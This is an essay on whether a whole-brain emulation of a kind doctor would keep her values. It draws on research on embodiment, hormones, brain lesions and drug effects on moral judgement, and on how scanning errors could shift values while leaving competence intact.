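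Engineers might have to copy the doctor's own version of something her body supplies, or a stand-in might be enough, such as a simulated heart that beats like a typical person's. They might be able to leave some supplies out. A stand-in is good enough wherever any healthy body would serve as well as hers, so a lot depends on whether her kindness requires her particular body.

### Two theories of what the body does

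Signals from the body reach the brain by several routes. The spinal cord carries touch, pain and the position of the limbs. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the base of the brain without passing through the cord. Hormones travel in the blood, and the eyes, ears and face have their own nerves. Critchley and Garfinkel (2015), in *Interactions between visceral afferent signaling and stimulus processing*, say that signals from the internal organs influence thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Few researchers would deny this, but they disagree about how strong the influence is.

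On the strong embodiment view, thought and feeling depend on a particular living body, so the mind couldn't be kept without it. *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes* (Moro, Beccherle and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of theories on which all human experience is grounded in sensing and moving. The older view treats the senses as inputs to a central mind and the muscles as its outputs. If the strong embodiment view is right, a perfect emulation of the doctor's brain without a body wouldn't think any of her thoughts.

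The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed a narrower idea that is easier to test, the somatic marker hypothesis. Most real decisions involve too many possibilities to work through. Damasio suggested that when a person considers an option, their body reacts, perhaps with a tightening stomach or a faster pulse, and that this reaction marks the option as good or bad. The person then reasons carefully only about the options that feel promising.

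He allowed for two versions of the process. In the "body loop", the body actually reacts and the brain senses the reaction. In the "as-if loop", the brain predicts how the body would react and uses the prediction. A good enough brain scan would capture the as-if loop, since it is inside the brain, but a copy would need a body to complete the body loop.

### The card game

Most of the evidence for Damasio's hypothesis comes from a game called the Iowa Gambling Task, which *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes in detail. A player makes 100 choices from four decks of cards without being told the wins and losses in each deck. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but some cards also carry a fine. In one of the $100 decks, one card in ten costs $1,250, so ten cards lose $250 on average. In one of the $50 decks, one card in ten costs $250, so ten cards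 gain $250 on average.

Most healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks. After a while, their palms start to sweat slightly before they pick from a bad deck. Damasio's colleagues found that patients with damage to an area of the brain above the eye sockets didn't sweat in this way and kept choosing the bad decks. In one experiment, the healthy players began to sweat, and to choose better, before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks.

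This is suggestive, but Dunn and colleagues point out that something else in the brain could cause both the sweating and the good choices. In a similar task with monkeys, the skin response came after the decision, as the animal waited for its reward. Later experiments also suggested that players understand the decks earlier than the first researchers thought. About a fifth of healthy adults play badly but presumably manage their lives well enough, so the game is an imperfect guide to how people make decisions outside the laboratory.

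*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects Damasio's hypothesis outright, treating it as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. It quotes his example of a squirrel that sees a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran". Researchers could settle the matter by studying the choices of people whose brains get less information from their bodies.

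### People who have lost part of the traffic

North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the card game to people with a complete spinal cord injury at the sixth neck vertebra, which cuts off most feeling below the shoulders and some of the signals from the organs. The 20 patients didn't differ significantly from 20 matched controls in which cards they chose or how much money they ended up with. If bodily feelings guided choice through the cord, the patients should have played recklessly.

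With groups of only 20, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. So the result counts against the idea that the cord is essential to good decisions, but the researchers could easily have missed a modest contribution.

In *Cross-species comparison of rodent and human decision-making in the Iowa Gambling Task*, Singh, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) studied a much bigger sample of people with spinal injuries, 92 in all. They pooled these patients with people who had epilepsy or depression and with rats that had undergone brain surgery. The pooled group made worse choices than healthy people and rats, but only 92 of the 247 human patients had spinal injuries, so epilepsy and depression could account for the result.

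Pure autonomic failure is a more direct test of signals from the organs. The nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate, so a frightened patient's heart no longer races as it used to. In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, Heims and colleagues (2004) had patients play the card game and take tests of recognizing facial expressions, working out what other people are thinking, and understanding social situations. The patients did as well as healthy people on all of these and worse only on a test of attributing emotions, a result the researchers thought needed confirming.

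Only six patients played the card game, but according to Dunn and colleagues, they chose from the good decks more often than the controls did. A small sample can hide a deficit, but it doesn't easily explain why patients would do significantly better, so the result is some evidence against Damasio's view. In support of his view, 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces signals from the body's nerves, played slightly worse than healthy people. Damasio's colleagues had published that finding only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review.

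Locked-in syndrome, caused by damage to the front of the brainstem, paralyses almost the whole body, including the face. Patients typically communicate by moving their eyes. They can usually still feel their bodies, so we can learn from them about the loss of movement but very little about the loss of bodily feeling. Moro and colleagues report no widespread problems with thinking on tests designed for these patients. Some patients struggled towards the end of a task, probably from tiredness, and those with damage beyond the brainstem had specific deficits. The tests were often multiple choice, which may have made them easier.

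In one experiment, locked-in patients were worse than healthy people at identifying emotions in faces, though not in pictures of emotional scenes. People with spinal injuries showed the reverse pattern. Perhaps we recognize a smile partly by starting to smile ourselves, which a person with a paralysed face can't do. If so, a copy of a doctor without a working face might be slower to notice that a patient was frightened.

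### Kindness after a spinal injury

The card game measures whether people learn to avoid losing money. A selfish person could play it perfectly, so it isn't much help in deciding whether the doctor would still be kind.

The review by Moro and colleagues contains more relevant evidence from a study in which 110 people with spinal injuries and 80 without answered a long questionnaire about their emotional lives. The injured group scored lower on self-regard, stress tolerance and impulse control, but the groups didn't differ on empathy, relationships with other people or social responsibility. The answers are self-reported, and almost everybody thinks they are considerate. Still, if spinal cord signals were a large part of what makes people care about one another, we would expect the injured group to score at least slightly lower on those last three measures.

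In another experiment, people watched videos of painful things happening to a hand or foot. People with spinal injuries judged the pain much as other viewers did, but their bodies reacted less, as measured by sweating, breathing-related changes in heartbeat and activity in the muscle that makes us frown. An emulation of the doctor might similarly know that a patient was in pain and want to help, but not wince.

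Whether the wince matters is an open question. It might be a by-product of concern that has already arisen in the brain, or it might strengthen that concern or make it harder to ignore when the person is busy. A questionnaire would be unlikely to detect this effect.

Moro and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and interpreted them as support for an embodied view of the mind. Many of the studies found weaker attention, working memory or mental flexibility after a spinal injury, although estimates of how many people have such problems ranged from about 17% to 60%. Abilities built up before the injury, such as vocabulary, were less affected.

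Some of this may have a more ordinary explanation. People with spinal injuries often have low blood pressure, interrupted sleep and trouble keeping warm. Many take several drugs, and around a quarter are depressed. In one experiment, warming patients to a normal body temperature improved their attention and working memory, while healthy people got no benefit. The patients' brains were working in poor conditions, which is different from lacking something that thought requires. If the missing signals were the main problem, higher injuries should do more harm, because they cut off more of the body. Only 2 of 14 studies in an earlier review found a link between the height of the injury and the severity of the problems, though some other studies have found slower thinking in people who have lost the use of their arms as well as their legs.

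### What the patients can't show

All these people had felt their bodies normally for years beforehand. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Pure Autonomic Failure* describes a disease that begins in middle to late life. Heims and colleagues suggest that this late onset may protect patients, who by then have well-established habits and an as-if loop to fall back on. Someone who had never felt their heart race might grow up with quite different emotions.

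This is a serious limitation for a theory of how minds develop, but a smaller one for copying. The doctor has also had a body for fifty years. An emulation made from her would start with the same habits and the same as-if loop, so the patients are a good comparison in this respect.

A bigger problem is that none of these patients lost every route between body and brain. In *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2005) describe the link between emotion and bodily arousal as only partly disrupted after the injury. North and O'Carroll's patients still had the vagus nerve, their faces and their hormones. In pure autonomic failure the core of the adrenal gland, which releases adrenaline, is relatively spared, and patients can still feel their muscles and skin. Dunn and colleagues complain that supporters of Damasio's hypothesis can explain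 away almost any negative result by pointing to a route that still works, or to the as-if loop.

This complaint matters to anyone building an emulation. If the as-if loop explains why the patients choose well, the scan already includes what is needed. If the remaining routes explain it, an emulation with no body at all could do much worse than any patient. Existing studies don't show which explanation is right, so a cautious engineer would supply all the routes.

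The studies also don't show what happens over a very long time. Brain scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure showed less grey matter in two regions that represent the state of the body, perhaps because those regions had received so little input. In a separate pilot study, 6 of 14 patients had some cognitive impairment, mostly in speed, attention and planning. An emulation that included the brain's ability to rewire itself might change in the same way. If it ran at a thousand times normal speed, it would go through a decade of missing signals in under four days.

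### Hormones

Hormones have to be considered separately because a nerve injury leaves most of them in place. Patients whose thyroid fails can become slow, cold and depressed. An emulation whose neurons had receptors for thyroid hormone but never received any might be in a similar state.

Doctors already have a lot of experience replacing hormones. After surgeons remove a thyroid, the patient takes a standard hormone tablet every day, and a doctor adjusts the dose using blood tests. Most people can live normally this way, even though the hormone is manufactured and comes in a single daily dose. A simulated gland could probably do at least as well.

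Some researchers have made much stronger claims about hormones, saying that they directly control how kind or trusting people are. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which one player could give money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger chose how much to return. Of the 29 men who had used a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin, 13 gave the maximum amount, compared with 6 of the 29 who had used a placebo.

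In 2020 a team that included one of the original researchers repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect on trust, only a hint of a small effect among people who weren't inclined to trust others. If the original finding were right, a small mistake in a simulated gland might make the copy gullible or suspicious. A trial published in 2025, which gave 1,000 men either testosterone or a placebo, likewise found no clear effect on generosity, although earlier experiments on a few dozen men had suggested that a dose made them less generous.

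The large trials are much better evidence than the small ones, and they are reassuring about short-term errors. But they tested single doses in healthy people, whose bodies returned to normal within hours. A simulated body that got a hormone wrong would get it wrong every day, and none of these trials shows what that would do to someone over a year.

### The gut and other people's organs

A person's values probably don't depend closely on their particular mix of gut bacteria. These bacteria make chemicals that can affect the brain through the blood and the vagus nerve, and mice raised without any bacteria respond abnormally to stress, so it's plausible that microbes influence behaviour. But a course of strong antibiotics kills a large share of a person's gut bacteria without changing their moral convictions. Surgeons also remove the whole large intestine, where most of the bacteria live,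 from some people with severe bowel disease. If values depended closely on these bacteria, patients' families should have noticed a change after such treatments.

In some stories, heart transplant recipients acquire the donor's taste in food or music, and some people take this as evidence that organs store memories. If they did, scanning only the doctor's brain would miss some of her memories.

In 1992 Bunzel and colleagues reported interviews with 47 heart recipients in Vienna. About 79% said their personality hadn't changed, and 15% said it had changed because they had nearly died. Only three people attributed a change to the new heart. In a 2024 online survey of 47 transplant recipients by Carter and colleagues, 89% reported some change in personality. The changes were about as common among recipients of a kidney or another organ as among heart recipients.

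Both studies asked people to remember what they had been like before a frightening operation, and neither had measurements from before it. People who feel that a transplant transformed them are also more likely to answer a survey about it. Recipients take steroids and other drugs that can alter mood, and many have just been rescued from a long illness. To show that a donor's tastes had moved with the organ, researchers would have to ask the donor's family about those tastes, test the recipient before and after surgery, and keep the family and the recipient from learning about each other, and neither study did anything like this.

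Heart transplants are better evidence for leaving organs out of the scan. Surgeons can't reconnect the nerves of a transplanted heart, so at first the brain gets almost no nerve signals from it, and only some of the connections grow back over the following years. Thousands of people have had heart transplants, and most seem to their families to be the same people as before.

### What a simulated body would need

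None of this evidence gives a reason to copy the doctor's own organs atom by atom. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must cover the whole body, but they do expect it to need a two-way connection. Engineers have to turn the model's output into speech and movement, and turn light, sound and body-wide chemicals such as hormones into input. A reasonable specification might look like this:

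| Supply | What the emulation would probably need |
|---|---|
| Signals from the organs | A simulated heart, lungs and gut that respond to what the emulation feels and does |
| Hormones | Normal human levels with daily rhythms, adjusted to the doctor's own blood tests |
| Gut microbes | Their usual chemical effects as a steady background, with no individual copy |
| Spinal cord | A standard set of reflexes, fitted to the nerve fibres that leave her brain |
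| Senses | Sight, hearing, touch, balance and pain, in the format her brain is used to |
| Muscles | A body of about her size and strength, with a face that moves |

Fitting the new body to the mind might be the hardest part. The doctor's brain has spent fifty years learning how far her arm reaches and how her voice sounds inside her head. A standard body would feel wrong all over at first. People adapt to artificial limbs and hearing implants, so she could probably adapt to this too, if the differences from her old body were small and stayed the same from day to day.

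Larger errors could cause terrible suffering. The brain detects how much carbon dioxide is in the blood and produces a feeling of suffocation when there is too much. An engineer who set the simulated level wrongly, or forgot about it, might create a woman who felt that she was drowning and could never pass out. Omitting the body wouldn't necessarily prevent pain, since some people with spinal injuries feel pain in parts of the body that no longer send any signals. A copy in such distress might be short-tempered, or might agree to anything that promised relief, and her owners could mistake this for a fault in the brain scan. They could also cause the distress on purpose, since anyone who controls her simulated body can frighten or soothe her without altering her brain directly.

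Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies the innate drives behind human social behaviour. In a reply to Soares's argument about kindness, he wrote that, for all he knew, those drives might work properly only in someone who has a human body and grew up in a family at the normal human pace. He was discussing whether to build those drives into an AI, which would have had no childhood. The doctor has already had a childhood, and the scan would include whatever effects it had on her brain.

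But a drive can also need continued feeling to sustain it. If part of what keeps the doctor kind is the warmth she feels when a patient relaxes and takes her hand, she may need to go on feeling it. Engineers could give her a hand and a sense of touch, and run her simulated body a thousand times faster to match her brain. But they couldn't speed up the patient, so a three-second squeeze of the hand would seem to her to last fifty minutes.

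## How small a copying error could change a person's values

Even with a suitable simulated body, an emulation of the doctor would contain mistakes, because no scanner measures anything perfectly. In an online discussion of Eon's fruit fly, a reader asked whether an imperfect human upload would lose its abilities or its alignment first. If abilities go first, a bad copy of the doctor will forget drug doses and lose track of her sentences, and her owners will know something is wrong. But she could pass every medical exam if her values go first, while caring less than the original did about whether her patients live.

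Nobody has an imperfect copy of a human mind to study, but injuries, diseases and drugs sometimes alter one part of a living brain and leave most of the rest unchanged. Some copying errors would do roughly the same.

### Intelligent people who care less

Damasio's patients who played the card game badly had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobes near the midline. In the early 1990s he and his colleagues also described "acquired sociopathy" in such patients. Their conduct got much worse after the injury, although they could still explain the social rules they were breaking.

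*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with prefrontal damage from a burst artery or the removal of a tumour. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and averaged 106, slightly above the population average. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses used interviews and family reports to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 3 (severely impaired), five of the six scored 3 on every trait.

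The patients then answered questions about 50 imaginary situations, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The patients gave ordinary answers when the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They all rejected plainly selfish harm, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. But in 13 harder cases, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people, the odds that a patient would approve were about five times as high as in either comparison group.

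In *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that many of the scenarios didn't set the greater good against a duty. Five professional moral philosophers thought only 8 of the 13 hard cases clearly did. Koenigs and colleagues therefore reanalysed their data using the philosophers' classification. The patients still chose the greater good 71% of the time, against 51% for healthy people and 49% for people with other brain damage. When the conflict was between duty and self-interest, the patients approved of the selfish action only 6% of the time, about as often as everyone else.

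Some moral philosophers would have agreed with the patients in choosing the greater good. The injury matters for copying because it seems to have shifted their judgement in a consistent direction without making them unintelligent. Their answers were hypothetical, though, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that nobody knows what these patients would do in a real emergency. When they played a game for real money, they were more likely than other people to turn down an unfair offer, even though refusing left them with less money.

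In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested a larger group on a task that took physical effort and paid real money. Their participants were 25 patients with this damage, 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. The groups did not differ in cognitive ability. On each turn, a participant could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle hard for up to ten. The credits went to the participant on half the turns and to a stranger on the rest.

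The patients earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but for the stranger they earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than people with damage elsewhere. After agreeing to work, they squeezed hard enough on 95% of attempts when the money was theirs and 87% when it was the stranger's, while healthy people managed about 97% for both. So the patients had the strength and understood the task, but they were less willing to make an effort for somebody else.

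The location of the damage predicted how a patient behaved, but the total amount didn't. Patients with damage near the midline tended to help the stranger less, while those with damage slightly further to the side tended to help more than other patients in the group. The centres of these two areas are only about 1.5 centimetres apart, so an engineer who knew only the general region of a copying error couldn't predict its effect.

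These injuries are enormous, though, by the standards of a brain scan. A cubic centimetre of cortex contains tens of millions of neurons, and any competent engineer would notice if that much were missing from a copy. The patients show that someone can lose part of their concern for others and keep their intelligence, but not how small an error could cause this.

### Two dementias that begin at opposite ends

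Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia usually begins with changes in personality, social conduct and emotion, while Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies, most of which included people with the frontotemporal disease. One study compared 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew the moral rules and could judge the less emotional dilemmas. Only the frontotemporal group had particular trouble with quick judgements that depend on emotion.

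Other studies in the review found that patients with frontotemporal dementia were too lenient towards people who tried to cause harm and failed, and too harsh towards people who caused it by accident. They seemed to give more weight to the outcome than to intent. People with Alzheimer's typically still recoil from hurting someone, even as their memory and abstract reasoning decline.

The order in which a failing brain loses abilities and values depends on where the damage begins. The same damage can also affect both. Frontotemporal dementia often impairs planning as well as changing values, and damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, can alter moral judgement. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with hippocampal damage were less willing than others to approve of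 harming one person to save several, whereas Koenigs' patients were more willing.

The evidence on frontotemporal dementia is also less consistent than Capitani and colleagues' summary suggests. In one of their studies, 26 patients made normal decisions in moral dilemmas, but 61.5% of them said they felt "extremely good" after the most painful choices. In another, which had only seven patients, those who favoured the greater good seemed to do so out of kindness. The larger study is worrying for anyone who plans to check a copy with a questionnaire, because a copy of the doctor could make the same choice as the original about which patient gets the last ventilator but feel delighted instead of sick.

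Families notice when a disease changes someone morally. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's or ALS, a disease that mainly affects movement. The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 30 traits and answered questions such as whether they still felt they knew who the patient was, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest loss of identity. Changes in moral traits best predicted loss of identity, while losing language had a weaker effect and memory loss had no measurable effect.

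The relatives rated the patient's traits and identity in the same survey, so an exhausted or hurt spouse may have rated the patient harshly on both. Still, *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship* also found no correlation between a patient's memory problems and the spouse's sense that the relationship had continued.

These results strengthen the earlier evidence from deep cooling. Families of people whose brains went silent during the procedure generally found them unchanged afterwards, and families seem to be most sensitive to the changes that matter here. A copy's family might forgive poor memory but be alarmed if the copy were colder than the original. But frontotemporal dementia eventually changes people drastically, and a husband might blame a much smaller change on a bad week.

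### Drugs that change what people want

A drug can change someone's behavior without destroying any neurons. People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine in the parts of the brain that control movement, and many take dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some people on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found such problems in 15.4% of 253 patients who took these drugs and 6.9% of 217 who didn't. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would account for about one extra case in every 12 patients taking them. Other surveys give very different rates, partly because they ask different questions:

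| Survey | What it counted | Share of Parkinson's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai clinic, 217 patients | Impulse control disorders | 4% |
| Spanish cohort, 613 patients | Impulse control disorders | 13% |
| European survey | Any impulsive behaviour, including excessive hobbies | 45% |

The Shanghai figure comes from Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*. The Spanish figure comes from *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, which found impulse control disorders in only 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The last figure comes from *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*.

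None of these surveys assigned the drugs at random, so patients who took them may have differed from the rest in other ways. But in Spain the risk rose with the dose, and in the European survey most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking the drugs. Both findings suggest that the drugs cause at least some of the problem. The Spanish patients who developed compulsions were more likely to have had such problems before, so the same change in chemistry can affect two people very differently.

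The drugs may not change these patients' values. A man who gambles away his savings may still love his family as much as ever and hate what he is doing. But his gambling harms them whether or not his values have changed, and a copy with a similar compulsion would be dangerous to put in charge of a budget.

Engineers might create such a problem by accident. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists because they help patients move. If an emulation moved slowly and spoke in a flat voice, an engineer might likewise turn up its response to dopamine until it seemed lively again. Each adjustment would improve the copy's abilities, and nobody would be checking whether it had also developed an urge to gamble.

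Drugs that act on serotonin seem to affect how much people mind hurting others. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that makes serotonin act for longer. According to NEJM Clinician, the 24 volunteers also took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different chemical. Citalopram made them more averse to harming someone personally, especially if they were already high in empathy. *Normal Human Variation* warns against reading too much into answers about imaginary dilemmas, in which people often disagree about what is right.

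Five years later, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real electric shocks. Each volunteer made 172 choices between different amounts of money and different numbers of shocks, which went either to the volunteer or to a stranger. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices. Leaving out an adjustment for losses, their model of how much someone would want to switch from one option to another is

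Δ*V* = (1 − *κ*)Δ*m* − *κ*Δ*s*,

where Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and *κ* is a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. As *κ* approaches 1, they would give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. With separate values of *κ* for shocks to oneself and to the stranger, the full model correctly predicted about 84% of choices.

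Among 89 volunteers, those who took one dose of citalopram priced each shock to the stranger at 73p, compared with 44p for those on placebo. They priced shocks to themselves at 60p, compared with 35p on placebo. The drug had no detectable effect on pain tolerance, and changes in mood didn't explain the result. Since people became more protective of themselves as well as the stranger, citalopram may have made them more cautious about harm in general rather than kinder.

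A further 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. People on placebo wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. This difference disappeared in people on levodopa, who gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole experiment. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04), and early results on oxytocin and trust looked at least as strong before a much larger trial failed to repeat them. The citalopram result is stronger and grew with the dose relative to body weight. But the 2010 and 2015 experiments had the same lead researcher, and a large repeat by another group would be better evidence than either.

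If the citalopram result holds up, a copy of the doctor with slightly overactive serotonin would probably seem very nice. She might also put off a painful operation that a patient needed. Her owners could easily miss the error because they would be looking for cruelty.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Copying errors can be random, making some synapses too strong and others too weak, or systematic, pushing many parts of the copy in the same direction. Suppose the doctor's reluctance to hurt people depends on the average strength of *N* synapses, and the scanner gets each one wrong by a typical 20%. If the errors are random and independent, the typical error in the average is 20%/√*N*. If the scanner also makes every synapse 2% too strong, averaging doesn't reduce that 2% error.

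| Number of synapses | Random error in the average | Systematic error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 2% |

The random error is ten times larger than the systematic error for a single synapse, but a hundred times smaller when added up over a million synapses. Halving the random error would therefore barely improve the copy.

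Even weakly correlated errors don't fully average out. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the typical error in the average can't fall below 20% × √*r*, however many synapses there are. A correlation of only 0.01 leaves a typical error of at least 2%. Correlations this small would be hard to avoid, since engineers would treat millions of synapses with the same stain and use the same rule to estimate their strengths from their sizes.

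A 2% error can have a large effect because the brain often balances large opposing influences. If a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, the difference is 5. Making only the excitation 2% stronger raises the difference to 7, an increase of 40%. Making both 2% stronger raises it only to 5.1. The worst systematic errors are therefore likely to affect one type of connection and not its opposite. The unexpectedly strong connection that Schuhknecht found onto an inhibitory cell hints that a scan could make such an error.

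### A few molecules of LSD

Some people discussing Eon's fly were more optimistic. One noted that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete some of their connections, round off their numbers or add noise. Brains work in messier conditions than computers, so he expected them to be at least as robust. He also thought single neurons matter less in larger brains. A worm with a few hundred neurons may need each one for a particular job, but a human has billions and could probably spare a few.

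Another commenter replied that networks can tolerate rounding because its errors are mostly independent, whereas LSD has a systematic effect. Someone who swallows 100 micrograms may have only about 1 microgram in the brain, which the commenter, using an estimate from an AI model, put at around ten molecules per synapse. The arithmetic is right, since a microgram of LSD contains about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ molecules, or about 11 for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. The drug would make up less than a billionth of the brain's weight, yet the person's experience would change greatly.

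The first commenter answered that LSD already has a marked effect on a small group of neurons in a dish, so it isn't a tiny error that grows as it spreads through the brain. Engineers comparing simulated neurons with real ones in a dish would quickly notice if all the simulated ones behaved as though on LSD. He hoped that a modest number of checks like this would make the model accurate enough for the brain's natural robustness to compensate for the remaining errors.

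He is probably right about LSD, and his broader point has statistical support. If cells typically differ from one another by 20%, engineers need to measure only about 800 of them to have a good chance of detecting a 2% error that they all share. Averaging across many cells cancels their individual differences but leaves systematic errors, which makes those errors easy to detect if the engineers know what to measure.

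Engineers may not notice such an error when they test an emulation against neurons in a dish. Citalopram makes the brain's own serotonin act for longer, so it would do very little to neurons in a dish that contained no serotonin. An emulation could get this process wrong and still match those neurons perfectly. The commenter who raised LSD similarly argued that a model missing an important signalling pathway may work well until something activates that pathway. He added that some systems in large brains depend on relatively few neurons. Engineers who tested cells from elsewhere would learn nothing about those systems, and random errors wouldn't cancel well across so few cells.

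Citalopram is also a better example of a hidden error than LSD. Volunteers who took it could still follow instructions and make 172 sensible choices, whereas a doctor who had taken LSD would soon be unable to do her job.

### Why most damage leaves character alone

People's synapses form and disappear all the time. People also lose brain cells as they age, hit their heads and have small strokes that nobody notices, and most of them stay recognizably themselves. Even a serious injury usually changes how someone treats others only if it damages particular parts of the brain. Koenigs' 12 patients with damage elsewhere had normal emotional responses and judged the dilemmas much as healthy people did. Lockwood's 15 comparison patients worked about as hard for the stranger as healthy people did, though the group was too small to rule out a modest difference.

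Diseases can also leave people's moral choices largely unchanged. In one of the studies that Capitani and colleagues reviewed, 19 people with Parkinson's made much the same moral decisions as 20 people without it. Ageing may even make people less selfish. Lockwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which older adults worked as hard for others as for themselves, while younger adults worked less hard for others than for themselves.

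The brain's ability to cope with losing neurons is good evidence that a copy could tolerate many small, scattered errors, but weaker evidence that it could tolerate systematic ones. All our ancestors lost neurons, so brains had ample opportunity to evolve a tolerance for that, but none of our ancestors had all their inhibitory synapses suddenly become 2% weaker.

A living brain can also adjust after an injury, sometimes by strengthening the connections that remain. An emulation could do this only if its engineers had copied the rules by which synapses change. Even then, as the crab and lobster models suggest, its neurons might return to their usual level of activity without restoring the doctor's original concern for her patients.

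### When the copy still seems competent

Engineers fix the faults they notice. The first emulations will probably have trouble speaking, remembering or moving, and their builders will revise them until those problems go away. Nothing in this process would correct a mistaken *κ*, because a copy that gives the wrong weight to a stranger's pain can still speak, remember and move normally. By the time a copy was good enough to employ, most of the faults that affected its work would be gone, but those that affected only its values could remain. This would happen even if copying errors damaged values less easily than abilities.

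The errors most likely to go undetected are small, systematic ones in how the copy responds to a neuromodulator or in one type of connection. They could shift many choices slightly without lowering the copy's IQ. An error concentrated in a small region could also go undetected, because an average over the whole brain would hide it. A scan that got 99.9% of synapses right would still get 170 billion wrong, and they could all be in the same part of the frontal lobe. A missing pathway that matters only under extreme stress might go unnoticed for years. Random errors spread evenly across the brain are probably the least dangerous to the copy's values, although they are the easiest to summarize in an accuracy figure.

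If a copy of the doctor made a quarter less effort for strangers, roughly the gap in Lockwood's experiment, she would still help most people who asked. She might skip a follow-up call or spend a few minutes less with a frightened patient, usually with a good excuse. Her colleagues have seen the original do the same on busy days, so they would have to compare many of the copy's choices with the original's to tell that anything had changed.

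## Scanning a brain and making the scan run

To emulate the doctor, engineers would have to preserve her brain, cut it up, photograph the pieces, trace every cell through the photographs, work out how each cell behaves and run the model. Any of these steps could introduce the small systematic errors that might change her values without making her less competent. Researchers have taken a fruit fly's brain through the whole sequence in a simplified form. Nobody has done this for a mammal, though researchers have mapped small pieces of mouse and human cortex in detail.

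### Preserving the tissue

To preserve a brain's shape after death, researchers pump a fixative such as formaldehyde through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it, and then remove the brain. The fixative links neighbouring proteins together, which stops the cells from falling apart.

A fixed brain has no electrical activity, but patients who recover from deep cooling show that a person can lose that activity and keep their character. A bigger problem is that a fixed neuron no longer responds to anything, so engineers who want to know how the doctor's neurons behave have to record them while she is alive. The Allen Institute describes how researchers recorded the activity of a piece of mouse cortex while the mouse watched films and YouTube clips, before the tissue was sliced.

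The fixative also reaches only tissue with working blood vessels. One narrowed artery could leave a small part of the doctor's frontal lobe to decay, and damage to a small region can alter values while leaving abilities intact. The process kills the doctor, so there would be no second attempt. Even a faithful copy would leave only one agent with her values, instead of the two described in the copying argument.

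### Slicing or expanding it

To image a brain with an electron microscope, technicians stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium and cut it into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so they can be hard to trace through thick sections. Some laboratories instead use a beam of ions to shave 5 to 20 nanometres at a time off a block of tissue, and photograph each new surface. This shows more detail but destroys each layer, so they cannot photograph it again.

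Sections tear, fold and go missing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that laboratories get reliable results with pieces about a millimetre thick and have more difficulty as the pieces get larger. A human brain is roughly 150 millimetres long, so engineers would have to cut it into about 150 slabs and match up the axons on either side of every cut.

The team that mapped the male fruit fly had a small version of this problem. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google says a generative AI model made the tissue look "as if the seams were not there". The model's output is a plausible guess about what the missing tissue looked like. That is reasonable for a fly when experts check the result, but in the doctor's brain it would replace a little of her with tissue that looks typical.

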